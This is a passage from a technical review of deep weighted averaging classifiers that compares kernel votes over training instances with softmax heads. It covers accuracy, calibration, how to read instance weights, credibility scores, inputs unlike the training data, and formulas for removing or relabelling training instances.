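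Even a linear projection with no hidden layers, trained for the weighted vote over training instances, performed about as well as an ordinary neural network on 27 tabular classification datasets (average ranks of 2.96 and 3.00).

These results seem to conflict with those of Card and colleagues, whose DWAC trailed slightly on all three of their tabular datasets. The two studies used different data, and their methods also differ. ModernNCA draws its voters from a large part of the training set, uses the plain distance and tunes its settings for each dataset, whereas the DWAC trains on small batches with a fixed kernel. Ye and colleagues scored classification by accuracy alone. Since the DWAC was worse calibrated on all three datasets, the probabilities from such a classifier are worth checking before use.

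The ranking dates from 2024, and none of the 20 competing methods is a network pretrained on synthetic tables, the kind that Miftachov and colleagues built on in 2026. The ranking shows that a weighted vote can match a leading tree method and beat ordinary networks, but not how a weighted vote compares with the best tabular methods of 2026.

### Retrieval in every layer

*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, October 2026) describes networks in which every layer, not just the head, looks up stored training data. For each training input, a layer stores the vector that entered it and a correction computed from the gradient of the loss. The layer outputs a kernel-weighted combination of these corrections.

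Among networks without convolutions, retrieval models were more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than conventional ones trained with plain gradient descent or Adam. But conventional networks trained with the FOOF optimiser did best on CIFAR-100 and matched the retrieval models on CIFAR-10, where the Muon optimiser gave the highest accuracy. The retrieval models were the most accurate only when each image was shown once.

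This result is not evidence about DWACs, because the stored values are error signals, not labels. The most heavily weighted entries would show which past corrections shaped the output, but they could not be read as votes for a class. The result does matter for comparisons between heads, because a conventional network can do worse than a retrieval method under one optimiser and better under another.

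### Voting on a frozen embedding

When the embedding is fixed, the linear layer usually wins. For the largest of the three DinoV2 encoders they tested, which learned from images without labels, Geirhos and colleagues got 83.6% on ImageNet with their best voting rule, or 84.1% when they also reduced the weight of training images that had contributed to wrong decisions. A linear layer trained on the same features reaches 86.3%, a figure they took from the DinoV2 paper. Without that adjustment, the vote makes about a fifth more errors than the linear layer. They repeated the comparison on other test images, with the ImageNet training set voting each time:

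| Test images | Linear layer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs selected to fool classifiers | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 59.3% | 61.5% |

The vote is more accurate than the linear layer only on sketches, and it trails most on renditions and on the photographs selected to be hard. Adding a huge collection of images labelled by another network raised the vote's accuracy to 68.0% on sketches and 73.7% on renditions, but the linear layer did not use those images, so these results are not comparable with the linear layer's.

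A linear layer can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but a distance on a frozen embedding or raw inputs counts them in full. Suppose one feature separates two classes perfectly, with the value 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and 100 other features vary at random with a variance of 1. The random features contribute about 200 to the squared distance between any two images, give or take 28, while a difference in class adds only 4. The nearest neighbours are therefore close to a random draw from both classes, whereas a linear layer that has found the useful feature makes no mistakes.

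The neighbours often include the correct label even when the vote picks the wrong one. For nearly 98% of validation images, the correct label appears among the 100 nearest neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the test image with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked it to choose. It reached 88.5% accuracy, against 69.6% without the neighbours. That beats the linear layer, but it loses the vote's appeal because the answer is no longer a sum of weight shares.

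A better compromise is to keep the encoder frozen and train one linear projection for the vote, much as the linear version of ModernNCA trains one on raw table columns. The projection can shrink useless features, which was the linear layer's only advantage over the vote in the example, and the prediction still comes from the training instances.

Calibration gives little reason here to prefer either the neighbour vote or the linear classifier. Geirhos and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for three sizes of DinoV2, measuring the vote's confidence as the number of the 100 neighbours that shared the most common label. They judged both to be well calibrated.

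### When averaging helps

Wang and Sabuncu conclude that the vote suits tasks with little data and subtle differences between classes, and that a linear boundary may suit classes that differ widely. With 20 photographs per flower species, a softmax head has to learn 129 numbers for each class (one for each of 128 features and a constant), while the vote has nothing to learn in the head. If two classes really are separated by a plane, a linear layer uses every instance to place it, whereas a vote near the boundary is noisier because it depends on the few instances that happen to be close.

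The second argument cannot fully explain the benefit, since both networks also have millions of parameters below the head. The vote may help more by changing what those parameters learn. Each training step compares images with a new random set of others, and 2,040 flower photographs form about two million pairs. Ye and colleagues explain the benefit of sampling neighbours in a similar way.

Having few training images per class seems to matter more for accuracy than having fine-grained classes. All three datasets with a clear gain in accuracy have 33 or fewer training images per class. Dog-120 is just as fine-grained but has 100 images per class, and the vote did slightly worse than the softmax head there. On iNaturalist the gain was within the noise. For calibration, the evidence points towards fine-grained classes mattering more, because all four fine-grained datasets improved. However,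 CIFAR-100 is the only contrasting case, and it is also much larger than the others. Training on 30 images per class from CIFAR-100 would separate the two explanations and take little compute.

ImageNet does not fit the rule neatly, because the vote did slightly better than the softmax head even though the dataset has about 1,280 images per class and mostly distinct classes. The rule also has not been shown to hold in medical imaging, which Wang and Sabuncu name as a promising use. None of their datasets is medical, and they trained their networks from random weights. A hospital would more likely start with a pretrained encoder, which lets the softmax head do well with fewer examples.

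### Running a fair comparison

The cleanest way to compare the softmax head with the vote is to train one network for each, then test both networks with a vote over the training set and with a linear layer fitted to the frozen embedding. The four results separate the effect of the embedding from the effect of the prediction rule. The ImageNet table at the start of this section contains three of the four. The missing result, a linear layer on the embedding trained for the vote, would show whether the extra accuracy comes from the vote or from a better embedding, which a softmax head could also use.

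The DWAC and the softmax network should have the same backbone, starting weights, image augmentation, data splits and embedding size. If the DWAC produces a 128-number embedding, the softmax network should have a 128-number layer before its class scores, as in Wang and Sabuncu's experiments. If one embedding is normalized to length 1, the other should be too.

Using the same settings for both methods can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one loss can be poor for the other. Each method should instead get the same number of tuning trials over learning rate, training length and label smoothing, as in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The settings must be chosen using held-out data. Schlegel and colleagues instead chose each method's settings by test accuracy and reported that same accuracy in their plots. Their lists of settings allow 960 combinations for one retrieval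 model and 90 for the FOOF networks, and the best of 960 attempts benefits more from luck than the best of 90.

Both the DWAC and the softmax head need their temperature tuned. Tuning can change the DWAC's predicted labels, so its accuracy has to be measured again afterwards. ECE alone can be misleading, because an extremely wide kernel predicts the class frequencies for every input, which gives an ECE near zero but a useless classifier. Log loss penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions, so it should be reported with accuracy and ECE.

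The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the accuracy gap. In the experiments of Card and colleagues, accuracy typically varied by 0.2 points between trials. Establishing a gap of 0.1 points at two standard errors would therefore take about 32 trials of each network, while five are plenty for a gap of 1.4 points. Different seeds only capture variation in training, so to measure the variation due to the test images, one should count the images that exactly one classifier gets right. If the softmax network alone is right on 60 images and the DWAC alone on 40, the difference of 20 is twice its standard error of 10 (the square root of 100), however many images both classify correctly.

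## Reading the weights behind one prediction

The main reason to choose a DWAC over a softmax head is that it can list training instances beside each prediction, since accuracy and calibration rarely give a strong reason. The list runs from nearest to farthest and gives each instance's label and weight, which people can easily misread.

### Kernel values are not shares of the vote

Card and colleagues show a picture of a boot that their Fashion MNIST classifier labels correctly, together with the four nearest training images. All four are boots, and the numbers beside them are 0.972, 0.970, 0.966 and 0.960. These are kernel values, which measure only how close each training image is to the classified one. At σ = 1/2, a kernel value of 0.972 means a squared distance of 0.028. It does not mean that the first image accounts for 97% of the prediction, because shares of a vote add up to 1 and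 these four numbers add up to 3.87.

An image's weight share is its kernel value divided by the sum over all 54,000 voting images. The printed list doesn't include that sum, but one can still estimate the share because each class has about 5,400 voting images. If the other boots all lie about as close as these four, each has a share of about 1/5,400, or 0.02%, and the four together have about 0.07%. Card and colleagues don't report these shares, which are rough estimates from the class size. The shares would be larger if many boots lay farther away.

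A training image with a low kernel value can still have a large share of the vote. In another example, the classifier also correctly labels a pair of wide-legged trousers. The four nearest images are all trousers, with kernel values of 0.268, 0.227, 0.187 and 0.154. If no other image were close enough to matter, the first would have 32% of the vote. It would then have far more influence on the prediction than any of the boots has on theirs, although its kernel value is less than a third as large.

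A reader therefore needs both the kernel value, to help judge whether the input resembles anything in the training data, and the weight share, to help judge how much one instance contributes to the result. Published lists differ in which one they print. Wang and Sabuncu divide by the sum, so a weight of 0.3 in their system means 30% of the vote. Card and colleagues list the kernel value, so 0.3 means a distance of 1.1.

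### Six lists

Card and colleagues print six such lists in all, two for each type of data:

| Input | Labels of the nearest instances | Kernel values |
|---|---|---|
| Boot | Boot (all four) | 0.972, 0.970, 0.966, 0.960 |
| Wide-legged trousers | Trouser (all four) | 0.268, 0.227, 0.187, 0.154 |
| "Drupal 6 dynamic menu item" | Drupal (all three) | 0.994, 0.994, 0.994 |
| "save data from editable division" | Matlab, Apache, Excel | 0.214, 0.133, 0.130 |
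| Man of 31, transport worker | Up to $50,000 (all five) | 0.999 for each |
| Woman of 30, capital gain of 99,999 | Over $50,000 (all five) | 0.883, 0.816, 0.695, 0.608, 0.460 |

For the trousers, all four labels agree and the pictures look similar, so the low kernel values are the only sign that the prediction may be unreliable. Card and colleagues explain that most trousers in the dataset have narrow legs, so the network has not learned to embed wide ones as well as narrow ones. They advise scepticism about this prediction, even though it is right.

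The two middle rows are titles of questions on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and the classifier assigns each title to one of 20 topics. The title about Drupal, a system for building websites, has three close neighbours, which concern a calendar view, the first item in a block and the role of a user. These tasks have little in common, but all three titles contain the word "Drupal". A reader can guess that the network placed them close together because of this word, and could test the guess by deleting the word from the new title and running the network again.

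The correct topic of "save data from editable division" is Ajax, a technique for updating web pages. None of the three nearest titles has that label. They are about passing data to a function, uploading data with Java and finding badly formatted email addresses. The low kernel values and the differing labels are both signs that the prediction may be wrong. The differing labels would still be visible if the training data were private and the system could show only labels and numbers.

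The last two rows come from Adult Income, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The man has finished high school, never married and works 50 hours a week. His neighbours, at 0.999 each, are people with low or middling education who do not live with a spouse. One is a 44-year-old woman who does clerical work, so neither sex nor occupation seems to have affected closeness much.

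The 30-year-old woman is a cleaner or handler with a high-school education, and the classifier gives a high probability that she earns more than $50,000. Her five neighbours are aged 22 to 56, do manual, clerical and sales work, and have between five and ten years of education. All six have a recorded capital gain of exactly 99,999, which looks like the highest value the field allows rather than an amount they all happened to earn. This shared value probably explains why the network placed them together, but none of the six is currently married, which could also explain it. Changing one entry in her record at a time and recomputing the embedding would show which entries affect it.

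Her list also shows that no fixed threshold separates high kernel values from low ones. A value of 0.883 would be high for the trousers, but Card and colleagues class her prediction as having low credibility, a measure described below. In this dataset an ordinary person has neighbours at 0.999, while hers drop to 0.460 by the fifth.

Wang and Sabuncu describe two misclassified photographs. One shows a cardinal, a red bird, and its most heavily weighted training images came from two species that the classifier confused. Users can take such a mixture as a warning even if they cannot identify the bird. The other shows a Barberton daisy, which the classifier placed closest to sunflowers, possibly because of their similar colour and shape. If the most heavily weighted images are all sunflowers, the labels give no warning, and the user has to compare the pictures.

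For text, Card and colleagues also suggest inspecting the attention weights of the underlying network, which indicate how much each word contributed to the embedding. They left user studies of whether people draw the right conclusions from lists of weighted training instances to later work.

### How many instances settle the label

Since a list shows only a few of the training instances, the rest might outweigh them. Adding up the kernel values of each class, starting from the nearest instance, shows exactly when this becomes impossible. The label is settled once the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than the sum of all the remaining kernel values, because the runner-up could not catch up even if every remaining instance had its label.

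In the five-instance example, A leads by 0.905 after the nearest instance, but the kernel values of the other four add up to 2.017, so they could still change the label. After the second instance, A leads by 1.646 and only 1.276 remains. The two nearest instances therefore determine the label but not the probability. Alone, they would give A a probability of 1, whereas the full vote gives it 0.56.

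The rule has a simpler form. Let $L$ be the total of the leading class so far, $S$ the total of the runner-up, $O$ the total already counted for all other classes, and $T$ the sum over all instances. What remains is $T-L-S-O$, so the condition is

$$L - S > T - L - S - O \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L > \frac{T-O}{2}$$

With two classes, $O$ is zero, and the listed instances of the leading class must hold more than half of the vote. With more classes, they may need slightly less.

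If 5,400 training boots have nearly equal kernel values with the test boot and everything else is far away, more than 2,700 of them, or 5% of the training set, must be listed before the test boot's label is settled. With two classes of equal size, the same reasoning gives 25%. This fits Card and colleagues' finding that most test inputs need a substantial proportion of the training instances to settle the label.

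The rule assumes the worst about the remaining labels, however, and the nearest few instances usually do give the right idea. The section on kernel width gave four of Card and colleagues' agreement rates between the single nearest instance and the full vote. The complete results, with the $k$ nearest instances voting, are:

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
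| Lending Club | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Adult Income | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Covertype | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On five of the nine datasets, the nearest neighbour alone gives the same label as the full vote at least 95% of the time. Agreement is lower on the other four, and for Amazon this is probably because star ratings are hard to predict. If 78% of the instances around a review share a label, the nearest one has that label 78% of the time, and a larger sample of neighbours identifies it more reliably.

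On Covertype, by contrast, going from one neighbour to ten adds only one point, and with 100 neighbours, 17% of the labels still differ from those of the full vote. Those 100 neighbours are about 0.02% of the classifier's roughly 470,000 training instances. On many inputs, the many somewhat more distant instances must together outweigh the nearest ones. For those inputs, a list of the top five would show the user a majority for a label that the classifier did not choose.

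Either of two changes avoids this. The program can print every class's share of the vote under the list, which adds ten numbers for Fashion MNIST and accounts for the whole vote. Or it can let only the $k$ nearest instances vote, so that a short list is the complete explanation. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) applied a kernel vote to the embeddings of trained softmax networks and tried different numbers of neighbours on 75,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy was close to its best with about 20 or more neighbours. But these networks had not been trained for the vote, and Covertype shows that 20 would not be enough everywhere, so the number of neighbours has to be checked for each classifier.

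### When instances tie

The order of a list can also mean very little. The kernel value of the nearest boot is only 1.3% higher than that of the fourth, and those of the man's five neighbours in Adult Income are equal to three decimal places. In the extreme case, called class collapse, all instances of a class have almost the same embedding, and so almost the same weight for any given input. Any five of the thousands of instances in the class would then explain the prediction equally well.

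Rounding errors may even decide the order of the instances. Programs often compute a squared distance as $\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert h_i\rVert^2-2\,h\cdot h_i$. In single precision, with squared lengths around 100, the result can be off by roughly 0.00001, so smaller differences between instances' squared distances are noise.

Researchers know this state best from softmax networks, where they call it neural collapse. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) describe it as a pattern that appears late in training, when the differences within each class shrink to zero and the class averages move as far apart as possible. They also proved that this is the best possible solution for the log loss with a penalty on large parameters, and that no worse solution is stable. Their proof treats the embedding of each training instance as a variable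 that the optimiser can set freely. The proof doesn't use the inputs, so nothing in it could keep boots with laces apart from boots without.

The log loss on a weighted vote is closer to the losses of supervised contrastive learning, which pull together instances with the same label and push the others apart. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that optimising such a loss often leads to collapse too. The usual contrastive loss averages over all pairs within a class, so it also pulls in distant members. In a DWAC, an instance needs only a few close neighbours of the right class for its loss to be low, and the pull fades once the vote is right (see the section on training). Collapse is therefore possible in a DWAC but not necessary.

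Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that classes need not collapse in practice. In a collapsed class of about 1,280 images, 90% of the weight would be spread over about 1,150 of them. Most of their validation images needed only about 100 to 500 neighbours to reach 90%.

Even in softmax networks, collapse may be less common than the theory implies. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured it while fine-tuning pretrained networks on two image and two text datasets. Their measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them and goes to zero under collapse. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. They conclude that collapse does not seem to occur in standard training on these datasets. A network trained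 from scratch until it makes no training errors could still collapse.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a collapsed class keeps any useful order inside its tiny cluster. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its embeddings formed five tight clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. To measure the match, they used a clustering algorithm to split every cluster in two without the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the result. It recognised the ten original classes in test images with 93% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

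If a DWAC behaves the same way, a new dog in the class "airplane or dog" would still get dogs at the top of its list, despite nearly equal weights. But Yang and colleagues found this finer structure in only two of three families of image networks, ResNet and DenseNet but not VGG. It also depended on how different the merged classes were. When they trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, though bicycles and motorcycles were both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. So the surviving order seems to distinguish very different things, whereas people usually want the list in an explanation to show close resemblances.

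*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves, in a simplified setting, that some solutions with the lowest contrastive loss keep the subclasses apart, but the one with the smallest parameters does not. With that solution, no linear classifier can tell the subclasses of test inputs apart better than by guessing. The paper also proves that subclasses can collapse together on the training set without doing so on new inputs.

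If the training boots have all collapsed to one point, a new boot at some distance from that point is equally far from every training boot. The kernel values can then be low and still tie, so a low value at the top of a list does not mean that the order below it is informative.

A program can check for tied weights by comparing the effective number of instances with the size of the predicted class. If the two are nearly equal, it should display the number of tied instances and label the ones it shows as examples of the class, not as the most influential instances.

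### Inputs far from all training data

A DWAC can be almost certain about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. The cause is the squared distance in the Gaussian kernel. Take one voter of class A at $a$ and one of class B at $b$, and let the input's embedding move away from the origin to a distance $R$ in the direction $u$, a vector of length 1. The ratio of the two kernel values is

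$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \exp\left(\frac{2R\,u\cdot(a-b)+\lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The exponent grows in proportion to $R$ unless $u$ is perpendicular to the line between the voters. Both kernel values shrink towards zero, but one shrinks much faster, and dividing by their sum hides how small both are.

For example, put A at 1 and B at −1 on a line, with σ = 1/2, and move the input to the right. The last column shows the probability with the plain distance that Wang and Sabuncu use, at τ = 1:

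| Position of the input | Class support of A | Probability of A | Probability of A, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.99999 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.00000000001 | Practically 1 | 0.88 |

The classifier is more confident at position 6 than at position 1, where the input coincides with an instance of A. With the plain distance, the probability stops rising. The input's distances to the two voters cannot differ by more than the distance between the voters, which is 2 here, so the ratio of their kernel values cannot exceed $e^2$, or 7.4. This limit protects less than it seems to, because trained classes often lie far apart. If the voters are ten units apart, the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

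The list of instances becomes misleading in the same way. When an input is far from the training data, the nearest instance usually gets almost all the weight and so looks like an excellent match. This can also happen in an embedding with many dimensions.

Softmax heads have the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, almost always give confident predictions far from the training data. Card and colleagues observed high probabilities on foreign inputs for their DWACs too. But a DWAC also provides the class support, which is the sum of kernel values before the division. In the table above, this support drops sharply as the probability rises.

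### Ranking the class support

A class support of 0.8 or 800 means nothing by itself, since it depends on the scale of the embedding and the number of instances. Card and colleagues give it a meaning by ranking it against held-out data. For every held-out instance $x_j$ they compute the class support of its true label, $s(x_j, y_j)$. For a new input $x$ and each possible label $k$, they then compute the share of the $m$ held-out instances that have no more support than the new input would have:

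$$p(x,k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\bigl[s(x_j,y_j)\le s(x,k)\bigr]$$

The highest of these values over all labels is the credibility of the prediction. One minus the second highest is its confidence.

Suppose ten held-out images have class supports of 3, 40, 310, 900, 1,400, 2,100, 2,800, 3,300, 3,900 and 4,600. A new image has a support of 1,500 for "boot", 30 for "sneaker" and almost nothing for the other classes. Five of the ten held-out images have a support of 1,500 or less, so the credibility is 0.5. One has a support of 30 or less, so the confidence is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An unusual image of trousers with a support of 0.8 for "trouser" and almost nothing for the other classes would have a probability near 1 but a credibility of 0, because all ten held-out images have more support.

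Credibility should be read differently from a probability because its values for ordinary inputs are spread about evenly between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable, and about one in twenty ordinary inputs falls below 0.05.

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on the error rate. If the classifier outputs every label whose $p(x,k)$ exceeds a chosen ε, the set of labels contains the right one for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantee also holds if another score, such as the softmax probability, replaces the class support. On Fashion MNIST, Card and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 0.2, and the error rate stayed within the limit for the class support and for the probabilities of both networks. The class support was slightly less efficient, since it produced a few more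 sets with several labels and a few more empty ones.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hold even when results for rare classes are poor. A class with 100 training instances can never have a support above 100, so its members may look unusual compared with held-out images from a class of thousands. Ranking each label only against held-out instances of that class would fix this, if there are enough of them. Card and colleagues leave guarantees for each class to future work. They also used the held-out instances to decide when to stop training, which slightly weakens the guarantee. Using a separate set for that decision would avoid the problem.

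The main benefit appeared on inputs unlike the training data. Card and colleagues trained a softmax network and a DWAC on Fashion MNIST clothing images, then tested both on handwritten digits. They computed credibility from the softmax network's probabilities and from the DWAC's class support. Credibility was low for the vast majority of digits with both models, but it was noticeably closer to zero with the DWAC.

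The difference was much larger on Covertype. Both networks were trained on six of the seven forest types and tested on the seventh, Krummholz. Both assigned nearly all of these inputs to spruce and fir, the second most common type, but the mean credibility was 0.9 for the softmax network and 0.2 for the DWAC. Ordinary inputs average about 0.5, so the softmax network scored Krummholz as more typical of spruce and fir than most real examples.

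A third test, in which classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were applied to images from the Tiny Images collection, showed little advantage. The two networks gave quite similar distributions of credibility. CIFAR-10's own photographs came from Tiny Images, so some of the images meant to fall outside its classes may well have belonged to them, showing cars or cats, for example.

These tests compare a softmax network using probabilities with a DWAC using class support, so they do not show that the DWAC's training is necessary. Kotelevskii and colleagues got good results by measuring density on the embeddings of ordinary softmax networks. They estimate how uncertain the kernel vote is at an input as

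$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{constant}}{N}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\text{density}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training instances, $p$ is the estimated class probability, and the density says how many training instances lie near the input. One way to estimate the density is to add up all the kernel values and scale the sum, which is the same as adding up a DWAC's class supports. Their kernel vote gave the same label as the softmax network for 97.5% of CIFAR-100 images.

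One test of the estimate is how often it gives a foreign input a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs, the estimate scored 89.7%, against 79.7% for the highest softmax probability. With a classifier trained on ImageNet and two collections of unusual images, the estimate scored 99.5% and 82.4%, against 80.4% and 28.2%. The 28.2% means that the softmax network was usually more confident about the foreign images than about the familiar ones. Someone who only needs to detect unusual inputs can therefore keep a softmax network and add a density estimate.

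### Foreign inputs that land among the training data

Low class support is a good reason for doubt, but high class support does not prove that an input is familiar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an unconstrained network can map inputs unlike the training data to the same embeddings as training instances, which is called feature collapse. It differs from class collapse, which brings together training instances that share a label. A network trained to tell boots from shirts need not keep information that does not help with that task, so a picture of something else may get the embedding of a boot. Its kernel values would be high, its neighbours would all be boots and its credibility would be normal, so only a person who compared the pictures would notice the mismatch.

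The two kinds of collapse are probably connected, since a network that discards all differences within a class may also discard the differences that set an unfamiliar input apart. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the theory of class collapse to assess feature collapse.

A common remedy is to limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, so that different inputs keep different embeddings. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the density ranges of familiar and foreign inputs overlapped without such a limit but not with one. Kotelevskii and colleagues also trained with a limit like this, though they report that their method works well enough without it.

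Card and colleagues did not use one, and their Covertype result shows that class support can work anyway. A builder can test a particular DWAC by comparing the class supports of inputs known to be foreign with those of held-out data. If the two ranges overlap, some foreign inputs will get convincing lists. If they don't, the test has ruled out feature collapse only for the kinds of foreign input the builder tried.

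## Removing or relabelling a training instance

With a DWAC, one can also remove a training instance from the weighted vote and calculate the new prediction exactly from the old one by simple arithmetic. A softmax head does not allow this.

### The removal formula

Let $f^k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, with $s_i$ again the weight share of instance $i$. Taking instance $i$ out of the vote leaves all embeddings where they are, so every other kernel value stays the same. The instance's own kernel value disappears from the total and from the support of its class. Dividing everything by the old total gives the formula of Wang and Sabuncu:

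$$f^k_{-i} = \frac{f^k - s_i\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=k]}{1-s_i}$$

In the five-instance example, class A has a probability of 0.563, and the nearest instance, which is labelled A, has a 0.310 share of the total weight. Removing that instance lowers A's probability to (0.563 − 0.310)/(1 − 0.310), or 0.367, and the classifier predicts B.

Wang and Sabuncu define the support influence of an instance as the change in the log loss when it leaves the vote. If $y$ is the true label of the input, this is

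$$\mathcal{I}_i = \log f^y - \log f^y_{-i} = \log\frac{f^y\,(1-s_i)}{f^y - s_i\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]}$$

A positive value means that the instance helped, since the loss rises without it. If A is correct, removing the nearest instance raises the loss by 0.43. The other four instances give:

| Instance | Class | Weight share | Probability of A without it | Support influence if A is correct | Support influence if B is correct |
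|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.310 | 0.367 | +0.43 | −0.37 |
| 2 | A | 0.254 | 0.415 | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| 3 | B | 0.208 | 0.711 | −0.23 | +0.41 |
| 4 | B | 0.126 | 0.645 | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| 5 | B | 0.103 | 0.628 | −0.11 | +0.16 |

Instances of the correct class always help and all others always hurt. Wang and Sabuncu prove that, within each group, support influence ranks instances in the same order as weight share. Unlike weight share, support influence also measures the size of the effect. If B is correct, instance 3 matters more than instance 1 despite its smaller share, because it supplies almost half of B's support.

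The last two columns differ only in the assumed label, so computing support influence for a new input requires knowing its class. The removal formula can be used without knowing the class, since it gives the new probability of every class.

If only the $k$ nearest instances vote and one of them is removed, the next nearest instance replaces it, and the program has to add that instance's kernel value to the total and to the sum for its class.

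### Changing a label

Relabelling an instance leaves the total weight unchanged, so its share moves from the old class to the new one and the probabilities don't need to be renormalized. Relabelling the nearest instance from A to B lowers A's probability from 0.563 to 0.254. If A is the correct class, the loss rises by 0.80, almost twice as much as after removing the instance. Moving a share between two wrong classes doesn't change the loss, though it can change which wrong class is most probable.

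These rules show how easily a predicted label can change. Removing an instance of the winning class changes the prediction if the instance's share exceeds the winner's lead over the runner-up. Relabelling it as the runner-up changes the prediction if its share exceeds half the lead, because the runner-up gains what the winner loses. In the example, A leads by 0.127, so removing either A instance changes the prediction, and relabelling an A instance as the runner-up would change it if the instance's share were above 0.064. If no instance of the winning class has a share above half the lead, a program can tell the user that no single wrong label decided the prediction.

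### Finding the instances that cause errors

Wang and Sabuncu used support influence to look for the causes of errors on photographs with known labels. For a beagle, the most harmful training images showed two other hounds, the redbone and the walker hound. For the misclassified cardinal, the ranking separated the two species that had dominated the weighted list into a helpful group and a harmful one. For the Barberton daisy, the most helpful images showed daisies of other colours, and the most harmful showed sunflowers. Wang and Sabuncu take this as confirmation that colour and shape misled the network.

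They suggest that a user could remove such confounding images from the support set. Removing them because of one prediction is risky. The sunflower photographs may well be labelled correctly, and deleting them would improve the prediction for one daisy but worsen predictions for new sunflowers. An instance should be removed only if it worsens predictions across many inputs, and measuring that requires a set of labelled inputs.

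Geirhos and colleagues did this at scale for their vote on frozen embeddings. They classified every ImageNet training image by its 100 nearest neighbours among the other training images and counted how often each image contributed to a wrong decision. They then tried hard pruning, which deleted the 26,257 images with at least 128 such errors, about 2% of the set. They also tried soft pruning, which keeps all images but multiplies the vote of an image with $v$ errors by $1.75/(1+v)$. One error reduces the vote to 88%, ten errors to 16% and 100 errors to 2%. Images without errors keep their full vote.

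With rank weights, hard pruning raised validation accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7% and soft pruning raised it to 84.1%, or roughly 250 more correct images out of 50,000. Soft pruning also raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points under the other three voting rules, while hard pruning never raised it by more than 0.1. Both methods need only one pass of the training set through the network. The direct approach for an ordinary network would be to train 1.28 million networks, each with one image left out.

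The rule reduces an image's vote based on its number of errors, regardless of how often it votes, so it penalises hubs, the images that appear in many lists. An image that appears in 2,000 lists and contributes to 100 errors keeps 2% of its vote. One that appears in 20 lists and contributes to ten errors keeps 16%, although its error rate is ten times as high. Part of the gain may therefore come from weakening hubs rather than from finding bad images. Dividing the errors by the number of appearances would separate the two effects.

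In a DWAC, errors should be counted on held-out inputs. Training has already moved each training instance towards its own class, so the training set would produce few errors. The encoder of Geirhos and colleagues avoids this problem because it learned without labels.

### Removing enough instances to change the answer

When thousands of instances share the vote, removing one has no visible effect. Suppose 5,400 boots with equal weight give "boot" a probability of 0.99 and the rest goes to "sneaker". The label would change only after about 5,350 of the boots were deleted. The size of the smallest set whose removal flips the label is therefore a better measure here than the effect of removing one instance. In a weighted vote, this set is easy to find by deleting instances of the winning class, starting with the nearest, until the runner-up overtakes it. No smaller set can work, because each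 step removes the largest remaining vote.

Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, searched for such sets to give people a way to contest a decision. They fine-tuned a language model, took the embeddings from its second-to-last layer and passed them to a classic model that a person can follow. They tried a vote of nearest neighbours, a decision tree, and a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest of a few clusters. The classic model makes the prediction, so the explanation applies to the classic model and not to the language model. Across three language models and two datasets, the accuracy of the neighbour vote ranged from 0.8 points below that of the original network to 1.0 above it.

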